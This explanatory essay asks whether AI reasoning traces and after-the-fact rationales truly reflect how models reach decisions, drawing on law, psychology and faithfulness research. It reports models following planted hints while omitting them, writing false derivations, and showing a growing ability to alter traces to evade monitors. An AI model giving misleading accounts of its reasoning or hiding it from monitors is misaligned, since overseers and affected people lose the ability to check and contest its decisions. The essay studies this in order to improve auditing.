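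English judges also stop authorities from contradicting their own paperwork. Hart, in *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons*, describes a council that approved 25 houses in a Cornish village and recorded that this accorded with a policy allowing about 12. In court, it produced evidence that everyone on the committee had known the proposal broke the policy. The Court of Appeal held that the judge should have disregarded this evidence. Hart sees a kind of deal here. Judges rarely hear witnesses in such cases, so the authority's version of the facts usually prevails, but in exchange it has to live with its official records. (The parish that brought the case still failed to overturn the permission, partly because the council had since retaken the decision with correct reasons.)

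In the planning case *Ioannou v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2014), the judge objected to an inspector's witness statement as a "backdoor second decision letter" and said that a court should in any case interpret the original letter before looking at the statement. Someone reviewing an AI system's decision could likewise read the trace before the later rationale. Otherwise the rationale will probably affect what she sees in the trace.

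In the EU, the treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights oblige the Union's institutions to give reasons, and national authorities have a similar duty when they act within the scope of EU law. According to New Law Journal's *European Union* (2010), the institution must disclose its reasoning clearly enough for the people concerned to understand it and for a court to review it. Union Syndicale's *Staff Matters* (2018), a newsletter from a trade union for EU staff, notes that the statement need not cover every relevant fact and point of law. The institution must in principle send it with the decision. According to Union Syndicale's *Staff Matters 36* (2026), an institution that gave no reasons at all cannot supply them during the court case, while one that gave inadequate reasons may exceptionally be able to add to them.

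### Laboratory data and medical notes

Inspectors who enforce record-keeping rules usually want to know whether a measurement is genuine, not whether a decision was justified. FDA inspectors look for records that are attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). Under FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity in drug manufacturing, a technician may not write results on a scrap of paper, copy them into the official notebook later and throw the scrap away.

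ALCOA was not designed for moderation, but applying it to the woman's post is a good way to find gaps in the file.

| Quality | In the laboratory | For the removed post |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Who weighed the sample | Which model version produced the verdict, under which policy |
| Legible | Someone else can read the entry | The platform can read the trace, not just store an encrypted copy |
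| Contemporaneous | The technician writes the weight down at once | The software saves the trace as the model produces it |
| Original | The first entry, or a true copy | The trace itself, not a summary |
| Accurate | The weight is right | The trace correctly describes what produced the verdict |

A platform could meet the first four conditions with good software, but the fifth is much harder. Regulators list it separately because the other four don't guarantee it. An inspector who doubts a recorded weight can sometimes weigh the sample again. For the post, the nearest equivalent is to rerun the model with the number of reports left out of its input.

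People can change electronic records without leaving a mark, so Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1997, requires secure audit trails for many of the records that FDA rules cover. The computer must log the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record. Since 2003, FDA has said that it will generally not enforce Part 11's audit-trail requirement, but FDA's other record-keeping rules still apply.

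An audit trail of this sort records operations and their times, but not the reasons for them. Under the 2011 version of the EU's Annex 11, which covers computers in drug manufacturing, anyone who changes or deletes important data should also document the reason.

Doctors sometimes have to write notes late, since they can't write while resuscitating someone. Medicare, the US public insurer, tells its claims reviewers to accept a delayed entry or correction only if the record labels it as one, gives its date and author, and leaves the original content visible. Reviewers must disregard entries that don't comply, even if this means refusing payment. This seems a better model for AI decisions than a ban on later explanations. The platform could keep the letter from the ninth day, as long as nobody could mistake it for a record made at the time of the removal.

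### People misreport their own reasons

Courts and auditors worry mostly about forgetfulness and dishonesty. Psychologists have found that even honest people can be wrong about why they have just done something.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when the experimenters asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked directly. In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered apparently unrelated questions. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of associated answers, such as Tide for a detergent, from 10% to 20%. The students gave other reasons for their answers,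 such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour and instead find a plausible cause, as an observer would. Nisbett and Bellows (1977) tested this with a task close to the recruiter's. Students assessed a woman's application for a counsellor's job, and the experimenters varied five facts about her, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The students' accounts of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had never seen the file, but matched the measured influences poorly, except when the students were judging her intelligence.

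The stockings experiment is less conclusive than its fame suggests. Newell and Shanks (2014) point out that shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and switched to each new pair unless it seemed worse. Shoppers who cited quality would then have been answering honestly, and position would have affected their choice only indirectly. This objection doesn't refute the other experiments.

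Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 13% of these trials, or about 26% counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the other trials, participants explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that the face they had actually chosen lacked. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between these explanations and explanations of real choices.

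Explanations given promptly can still be false. The participants in these studies explained themselves within minutes, or even seconds, so fading memory can't account for the errors.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, thought that much of the trouble with people's reports of their thinking came from how they were questioned. Someone asked why they did something has to work out an answer, while someone asked to think aloud as they solve a problem only has to voice what is already in short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon also accepted reports made just after a short task, but expected people to fill gaps with inference as the delay grew. Even good think-aloud reports leave out anything that never reached the person's attention.

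Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) later combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people performed (a correlation of −0.03), though it could slow them down. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts as they worked improved their performance, so it changed the thinking it was supposed to record. A running report of thoughts is therefore better evidence than a running justification, and it isn't clear which a model's reasoning trace resembles.

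### Which arguments apply to a model?

Human memory fades, which is the best-known argument for early records, but a language model does not forget in this way. If the platform gives the same version of the model the same prompt and trace nine days later, the model will process exactly the same words. But if the platform has kept only the post and the verdict, the model has no record of its original run and can only guess, like the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment. If the developer has withdrawn that version, the guess will come from a different model. Good storage solves this part of the problem, but it does not ensure that the model can describe its own workings accurately. For example, the model that added 36 and 59 described carrying digits, which it had not done.

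Knowledge of the outcome also distorts later accounts. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had 112 anaesthetists judge the care in 21 cases, each with two versions that differed only in whether the harm was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent. A model could show the same bias if its prompt reveals that the patient died or that the user has appealed. Platforms can leave the outcome out of the prompt, which gives them an advantage over hospitals, whose surgeons already know what happened to the patient.

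The argument about tailoring applies even more strongly to models. Although a model has no career to protect, the company that prompts it has its own interests at stake. The company could request twenty rationales at almost no cost and file the one its lawyers like best, whereas Westminster's housing officer could hardly have sworn twenty statements. Cross-examination would not help much, because the model would just generate more explanations of the same kind. A company that wants anyone to believe a later rationale should at least keep the prompt and every version the model generated.

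Recording reasons early also commits the writer to them. An official who knows that she must defend her reasons in court may think harder before she signs the letter. A model faces no such consequences, and it normally doesn't carry the experience of one case into the next. An early trace can commit the platform, but only if the platform keeps it and somebody later has the power to compare it with what the platform says.

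Investigating a model later can also reveal more than anything written at the time, as it did with the trigonometry problem. Nobody can find out what the housing officer would have done if a reply had arrived from Greece, but the platform can rerun its model. The objection to relying on late testimony therefore doesn't extend to late experiments. The platform has reason to save both the trace and everything it would need to run the decision again.

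### If human reasons also come afterwards

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and evaluate others' arguments. People often reach conclusions by intuition and then look for reasons to support them. On this view, even a letter an official signs on the day of her decision may be a justification after the fact, and it seems unfair to reject a model's explanation for the same fault.

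The courts' rule doesn't depend on the official's psychology, however. In *Chenery*, the justices asked whether the SEC's stated grounds could support its order, not what the commissioners had been thinking. Italian administrative law is also concerned with the stated facts and legal reasons, and treats the psychological side as irrelevant. Courts want a public body to choose its grounds before it decides, so that other people can challenge them. A reason can serve this purpose even if the official had an intuition about the answer first and thought of the reason a moment later.

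Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that people will be lazy about their own arguments and demanding about other people's. This arguably strengthens the case for recording reasons early, because critics can only scrutinise an argument if it doesn't change. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested the prediction by asking participants to give arguments for their answers to logic problems, and later showing them one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument, and they were more likely to do so when their original answer had been wrong.

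The objection is right that a record made at the time doesn't prove what caused a decision. The woman can hold the platform to the reasons in the trace, but the forty-three reports may still have influenced the decision.

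## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows how it reached its answer, but often only in part. Experiments show that many models use their reasoning traces to produce their answers, but that the traces often leave out facts that changed those answers. A reader usually can't tell from the text whether a trace has left out such a fact. To find out, someone has to change, for example, the prompt, the trace or the model itself, and see whether the answer changes.

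### Four conditions for a faithful trace

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four conditions. The table shows how they apply to the trace in which the model wrote that the woman's comment likens an ethnic group to rats, that rule H2.f forbids this, and that the policy has no exception for quotations.

| Condition | What it requires | Question about the woman's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step affects the answer | Would the verdict change if the trace stated that the policy allows quotations? |
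| Causal dependence | The answer results from the stated reasoning | Would the model have removed the post whatever it wrote first? |
| Completeness | The trace includes every factor that mattered | Did the forty-three reports influence the verdict? |
| Soundness | The reasoning is correct | Does the policy really have no exception for quotations? |

Barez and colleagues illustrate causal dependence with a triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 cm long, giving a perimeter of 30 cm. If the prompt includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32, the model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The answer then doesn't depend on the geometry in the earlier steps.

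Barez and colleagues call all four conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary, but they also accept that soundness is not strictly required, because a faithful trace can record bad reasoning. It seems better to leave soundness out of the definition.

Careful reading does catch some failures. In another of their examples, a model calculates a hypotenuse as 16, uses 13 in the next step without comment, and gets the right perimeter. The model must have corrected the error outside the text. Most unfaithful traces probably contain no such contradiction, so researchers have to run experiments to detect them.

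### Planted hints

In the simplest experiment, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to that option, the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint.

Barez and colleagues describe an early test from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave hints to models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes similar research in which models used a hint while writing that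 they saw none in the question.

These percentages apply only to answers that a hint changed, so they don't mean that 75% of all Claude 3.7 Sonnet traces were unfaithful. They also depend on the hints used. In a different study cited by Barez and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time instead of 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports the same kind of variation. A model's faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of the test.

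A hint test detects only the influences that the researcher planted. A model that always acknowledged hints might still omit other factors or pad its traces with steps that did not affect the answer. A trace can also mention a hint that had no effect, for example when the model compares its finished answer with the professor's. The method works best when someone already suspects a particular influence. Deleting the forty-three reports from the prompt reverses the test by removing a suspected influence instead of adding one.

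### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

Other tests leave the question alone and change the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four changes on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

1. They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once.
2. They had another model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.
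3. They had another model reword the trace without seeing the question.
4. They replaced the trace with dots.

The effect of cutting the trace varied widely by task. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

In one of the algebra problems, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population had at least four. When a mistake inserted into its reasoning trace changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still gave the correct figure, so the model must have been relying on the trace.

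Rewording the trace made almost no difference to accuracy, which is evidence against the wording containing a hidden code. Replacing the trace with dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone didn't explain why reasoning helped. These results may not apply to newer models. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models trained to use meaningless filler solved more problems with it.

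All four changes test whether the model uses the trace, not whether the trace is complete. If cutting the sentence about quotations reversed the woman's verdict, the sentence mattered, but the reports might have mattered too. Edited traces can also be unlike anything the model would write. Barez and colleagues warn that the answer may then change because the text is strange, even if the missing step was unimportant.

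Resampling reduces this problem. A researcher goes back to the point just before a step, lets the model write a new step and continue to an answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer stays the same when the new step makes a different point, the original step was probably unnecessary. Every version is the model's own text, but the test takes many runs, and the model may return to the original point a few sentences later.

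### When either of two reasons would be enough

Removing one step at a time can give the wrong result when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. For example, the man with pneumonia was in hospital last month and took an antibiotic there. If the guideline advises a different class of drug when either fact is true, and the model follows it, removing either fact alone would leave the answer unchanged, and the test could wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

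| Facts available to the model | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Hospital stay and earlier antibiotic | Different class |
| Hospital stay only | Different class |
| Earlier antibiotic only | Different class |
| Neither | Standard drug |

When an auditor removes the hospital stay, the model's answer does not change. It also does not change when she restores the hospital stay and removes the antibiotic. She may conclude that neither fact mattered, although the model may have used both.

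The way Barez and colleagues apply their relevance condition can lead readers to assume that a model didn't use a step because deleting it left the answer unchanged. They describe a model that still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", and they count that step as causally irrelevant. But they attribute the result to redundancy, since networks often have several routes to the same answer and another can take over when one is blocked. If so, the model may have been using the step until it was deleted.

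The auditor can do better by removing facts in combination. Removing both facts changes the recommendation, so at least one of them mattered. The Shapley value, which SHAP uses to divide up a score, would give each fact half the credit. But the number of runs grows quickly. Ten facts have 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all, and running each combination 20 times would take 20,480 runs. Testing only single facts and pairs takes far fewer runs, but it fails if any one of three facts would be enough to produce the recommendation.

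Even testing all 1,024 combinations would not show whether the model used both facts, or used only the hospital stay and would have fallen back on the antibiotic if the stay had been missing. Both possibilities produce the same table, so only examining the original run could distinguish them.

The doctor may not care which fact the model used, because either is a good reason. It matters more to the rejected warehouse planner. If his career gap and his lack of a particular certificate were each enough to keep him off the shortlist, he would still be rejected with the gap removed from his CV. The company could then tell him in good faith, but perhaps wrongly, that the gap had played no part.

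### Unlearning a step

Deleting a sentence such as "light can travel through a vacuum" from a model's written reasoning doesn't remove that knowledge from the model. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to remove the knowledge from the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

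They split each trace into sentences and retrained a copy of the model to make one sentence less likely. The copy still gave the same answers to other questions about 95% to 99% of the time. They then asked it the original question and made it answer without reasoning. If the retraining changed the answer for at least one sentence in a trace, they counted the trace as faithful.

After unlearning, the answer changed for 22% to 71% of traces, depending on the model and the questions. Tutek and colleagues treat these figures as minimums because, when the answer stays the same, the trace may be unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed or the model may have had another valid route to the answer.

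The test is weaker evidence about traces than these figures suggest. The altered model answers without writing a trace, so a changed answer shows that the model depends on the knowledge cited in the trace, but not that writing the trace helped. Tutek and colleagues also had to leave out every question on which the model answered differently with and without a trace, the ones where the trace clearly made a difference. All four models were small. The method also needs access to the weights, so a platform could try it on gpt-oss-safeguard but not on a hosted model.

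People in the study were also bad at recognising which steps mattered. They rated how well 100 steps supported the model's answers, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the measured effect of making the model unlearn those steps.

### Tracing the computation

Researchers can also look for the cause inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Their method, set out in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the network with more readable parts trained to imitate them. It then maps how one internal feature leads to another as the model produces a particular answer. With this method, they found the lookup table that the model used to add 36 and 59.

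Barez and colleagues cite a model's misleading account of carrying digits as evidence against reasoning traces, but the model gave that account after it had answered, so it is better evidence about later rationales. The trigonometry problem with the planted answer is stronger evidence against traces, because the model wrote its false derivation before answering.

Unlike hint tests, tracing can reveal causes that nobody suspected. But it examines an imitation of the model, which may differ from the original. Barez and colleagues add that detailed methods are hard to apply to large models, and most analyse one token at a time, whereas a step in an argument may take a whole sentence.

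In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) tracked the concept of safety through the reasoning traces of Qwen 3-4B. They compared the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe requests for music playlists and used the average difference as a safety signal. Then they inserted an error halfway through each trace. The signal soon recovered in some cases but stayed altered for several steps in others, as though the model was carrying the error forward.

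The lasting changes occurred in hard cases, which Li and colleagues defined as those where an inserted error made the model perform worse. It isn't surprising, then, that the model's internal activity also changed more in these cases. Still, the combination of methods is promising because it can show where in the trace an edit stops having an effect. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar combination for logic and arithmetic.

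### Is a trace unfaithful if it omits a hint?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, argues that hint tests have made traces look worse than they are. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the traces failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then ran other tests on the same traces. Replacing the trace with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. For one model, the unlearning test found a step that mattered in at least half of the traces it could assess. Many traces therefore helped to produce the answer even though they omitted the hint.

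Both can be true if the hint works through the trace. Suppose a researcher measures how likely the model is to remove the woman's post, and swaps traces between prompts with and without the reports:

| Reports in the prompt? | Trace supplied | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the reports in view | 20% |
| Yes | Written without the reports in view | 35% |
| No | Written with the reports in view | 70% |

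Adding the reports while keeping the trace fixed raises the chance of removal by 15 percentage points, which is their direct effect. Switching to the trace the model wrote after seeing the reports, while keeping the prompt fixed, raises it by 50 points, which is their indirect effect. That trace might never mention the reports. Seeing them might have led the model to read the quotation as the woman's own opinion, which then led to the removal.

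Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three models when the hint came from a professor. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, the direct effect was usually larger, so those traces look more like rationalisations.

They also argue that many omissions happen by chance, because a model that leaves out the hint once may mention it on another attempt. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor's hint was close to 90%. For the other two it stayed below 50%, and more attempts made little difference for the other kinds of hint. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would also have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), so the 90% figure doesn't show that the single trace a platform files for each decision is likely to mention it.

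Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous because so many people rely on traces. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and it labelled 217 as basing a method or a safety argument on the assumption that traces show how models reason. They also reject the objection that people rationalise too, because investigators can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, whereas many users of traces check nothing. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

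For decisions that people may contest, Barez and colleagues have the better argument. The woman needs to know about the reports, and a trace that carried their influence without mentioning them would mislead her, whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava's results are more useful to engineers, who would be wrong to dismiss a trace as having no effect on the answer just because it omits a hint.

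### Tasks that need written steps

A trace is better evidence of how the model reached its answer when the model could not have done so without it. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of a search, in which each step depends on the result of the previous one and nobody knows in advance how many steps it will take. A single pass through the network can't reliably do this because it performs a fixed amount of computation.

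The algebra problems in Lanham and colleagues' study fit this explanation, as do their addition tests, where the trace mattered less when the sums were easier. The trace also mattered less for bigger models. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than one with 175 billion did. Whether a task needs written steps therefore depends partly on the model.

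A model can probably judge one comment against one rule without writing out steps, so many moderation traces may be unnecessary for reaching the answer. It is more likely to need written steps for a treatment plan that has to reconcile six drugs with a patient's kidney function. A provider can easily check by having the model answer the same cases without written reasoning. If the answers hardly change, the provider has little reason to think that the traces produced them.

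Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer. For example, a model may need to write out the dose calculations but choose the drug because of the admitting doctor's note, which the written reasoning never mentions.

### What developers report about current models

Frontier models can do more and more without writing out their steps. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed up to October 2026. OpenAI reported that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without a written reasoning trace "is greatly expanded". It also reported that monitorability, or how well someone reading the traces can detect misbehaviour, had decreased substantially. In some scenarios, Astra's traces were less faithful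 than those of an earlier model.

Anthropic's tests consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning traces were still legible and informative.

Developers also test whether a model can change its trace on request. Astra was much better at this than earlier OpenAI models, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly better than Claude Mythos Preview with the most effective prompt. Gemini 4 Argon was no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro after Google DeepMind adjusted for trace length. Earlier research had found that models were poor at this, which was a reason to trust their traces. That reason is now weaker, although a model that can control its trace won't necessarily use that ability to mislead anyone.

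OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The worrying results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, which a platform's moderation prompt would not do. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Monitorability is a lower standard than a disputed decision requires. A monitor succeeds if the trace contains some sign of misconduct, even if the trace omits most of the model's reasons, but the woman needs the reasons for one particular removal. Davies and Bearman recommend a set of faithfulness tests that would come closer to her needs, including hint tests, changes to the trace and rewording. Developers would report the results from before and after the final stages of training. No leading developer publishes such a set, and each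 measures faithfulness differently, so a company choosing between hosted models can't compare their scores.

### Reasons written to fit a known answer

Even if a trace is imperfect evidence, it may still be better than an explanation written afterwards. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how knowing the answer affects the reasoning a model writes. The researchers gave a small Qwen model questions with finished answers and had it write the reasoning in between. They measured how uncertain the model was about each next token, with and without the answer in view. The more the answer reduced this uncertainty, the more it was influencing the text.

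When the model was told not to reveal the answer, fewer of the answer's words appeared in its reasoning, but the answer influenced the text more strongly. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. A platform that asks a model to explain a removal "as if you did not know the outcome" risks getting an explanation that looks more like independent reasoning but depends more on the verdict. Leaving the verdict out of the prompt would avoid this, but the model would then be making a new decision instead of explaining the old one.

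Wang suggests that research on human decisions should compare the original reasons with rationales written later for the same choices, as a control. The same control would work here. A platform could give a model the woman's post and the verdict, have it write a rationale, and put that rationale and the original trace through the same test. If the rationale scored as well as the trace, the test would provide no evidence that the trace was the better account.

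### Auditing a sample of traces

A platform that wants to know how often its traces mislead people has to test a sample. It should draw the sample at random from all its decisions, because appealed cases probably contain more mistakes than the rest. It should decide in advance which influences to test, such as the number of reports or the author's name. It should then run each case several times with and without them, since verdicts can vary by chance.

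The omission rate depends heavily on which removals the platform counts. Suppose it samples 1,000 removals and finds that the number of reports changed the verdict in 80 of them, and that the traces for 60 of those 80 did not mention the reports. The omission rate is 75% among the affected cases but 6% among all removals. The platform should publish both figures, or readers will compare its 6% with another company's 75%.

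For large samples, another model usually judges whether each trace mentions the influence. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judging model against their own labels. It agreed with them 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real (its precision), and it found only 31% of the real ones (its recall).

All three figures are consistent with a set of 1,000 traces, 161 of which mention the hint. The judge would find 50 of these, miss 111, and wrongly report a mention in another 89. Its total of 139 would be close to the true total, but most of the traces it listed would not mention the hint. A judge that always answered "no mention" would agree with the human labels more often, 84% of the time.

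An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct the total. This judge wrongly marks 10.6% of the traces that contain no mention as containing one, so the corrected rate is (13.9 − 10.6) ÷ (31 − 10.6), or about 16%. But the divisor is so small that an error of two percentage points in the measured rate would move the corrected rate by about ten. Finding a better judge or paying people to read the traces would be more sensible than relying on the correction.

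Small samples add further uncertainty. If 10 traces in a random sample of 100 are unfaithful, the usual 95% range for the true rate, called the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is 0.1, n is 100 and z is 1.96. This gives about 6% to 17%. With 100 unfaithful traces in 1,000, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%. Even if the auditor finds no unfaithful traces in 100, the true rate could be as high as 3.7%, which would be 37,000 traces in every million decisions.

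The interval accounts only for random variation in which posts were sampled. It does not cover the judge's mistakes or influences that nobody tested, and it is too narrow if many of the sampled posts come from the same harassment campaign. The woman also can't learn from an overall rate whether her own trace is misleading. The platform would have to rerun her case to find out.

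## What have tests of reasoning in medicine and moderation found?

When researchers delete a fact that a medical model has cited, the model usually gives the same answer. When they insert a wrong suggestion, the model often follows it without mentioning it in its explanation. The second finding is more serious, because exam questions tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so losing one need not change the answer. Researchers have tested moderation models much less and have mostly not checked whether the rule a model cites decided the case.

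### Three commercial models on exam questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with a short quotation from the question. Then they replaced one quoted passage at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked again. The answer changed for 10% of steps with ChatGPT, 11% with Gemini and 12% with Claude.

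The test removes a fact from the question rather than a step from the trace. An unchanged answer can prove little, as one published example shows. In it, a six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and a blood smear shows microbes inside large bubbles in his white cells. The model cited "recurrent bacterial infections", so the researchers redacted those words. But the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections, so the model lost almost no information. The hair and the blood smear also pointed to the right diagnosis, a rare inherited disorder called Chediak–Higashi syndrome.

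In the same study, redaction did more harm than good for all three models, though Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removing steps helped more often than it hurt. They mistakenly compared the percentage of right answers damaged with the percentage of wrong answers rescued, without accounting for how many more right answers there were. For ChatGPT, these rates were 5% and 31%, but it first answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly, so redaction damaged the equivalent of about 4.6 right answers and rescued about 2.5 wrong ones. The rescue rates also rest on only 8 to 14 questions per model, and a model that is unsure of an answer may change it for almost any reason.

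The hint test is better evidence. The researchers added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. The models chose that option almost every time when the line was true, and usually chose it even when the line was false.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Followed the wrong hint | Accuracy with the wrong hint | Explanations that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 74% | 26% | 0 of 100 |
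| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 80% | 20% | 51 of 100 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 85% | 13% | 0 of 100 |

Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint. The researchers counted mentions by searching for phrases such as "based on the hint", which could miss subtler ones, and they had asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning. It is not surprising that a model accepts an answer the user gives it. Its failure to mention the hint matters more, because a doctor reading the explanation would see only a medical argument for an answer that somebody else had supplied.

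A subtler cue had almost no effect. When the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option B, the models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. A similar pattern had biased older models' answers in 2023.

Finally, five physicians and ten lay people rated the models' replies to 30 questions from an online medical forum, on a scale from 1 to 5. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, giving ChatGPT 4.03, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49, but the lay raters trusted all three about equally, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83. Neither group could judge faithfulness, because they read only the finished replies.

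### Do the cited concepts matter?

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, turned a similar deletion test into a score. They asked six models to answer 150 MedQA questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. Then they deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer:

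CFS = |{c ∈ C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| ÷ |C|

Here C is the set of concepts that the model cited, q is the question and A is the model's answer.

In the worked case, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium and used to drink heavily. GPT-4o-mini predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone, a sign of DiGeorge syndrome, and cited five concepts.

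| Cited concept | Did deleting it change the answer? |
|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | No |
| Cardiac anomalies | Yes |
| Maternal substance use | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Yes |

Three of the five deletions changed the answer, so the score is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. However, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism are the model's conclusions, and neither appears in the published summary of the case, so it is unclear what the researchers could have deleted to test them. Counting only the three concepts that describe the baby or her mother would give a score of 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33.

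Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of cited concepts passed the test. Correct answers scored lower (0.212) than incorrect ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add plausible medical language.

Redundant clues would produce the same pattern. If an easy question contains several findings that each settle the diagnosis, a model that uses all of them will score zero, for the same reason that single deletions failed in the pneumonia case. Scores were in fact lowest on easy questions. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 0.035 on the questions that most models got right and 0.382 on the hardest, of which there were only 23.

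Unstable answers could explain the rest. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times without changing its medical content, and counted how often each model's answer changed. These counts can be compared with the deletion results.

| Model | Answer changed after harmless rewording | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30% | 28% |
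| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 51% | 28% |

For three of the six models, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as deleting a concept that the model had cited. Rewording alters more of the text than deletion does, so the columns aren't perfectly comparable, but they suggest that many concepts counted as "necessary" only because the model's answer was unstable. In the newborn's case, one of the three rewordings changed the diagnosis. Answers are least stable when a model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, which would raise the scores of incorrect answers without making their explanations any more faithful.

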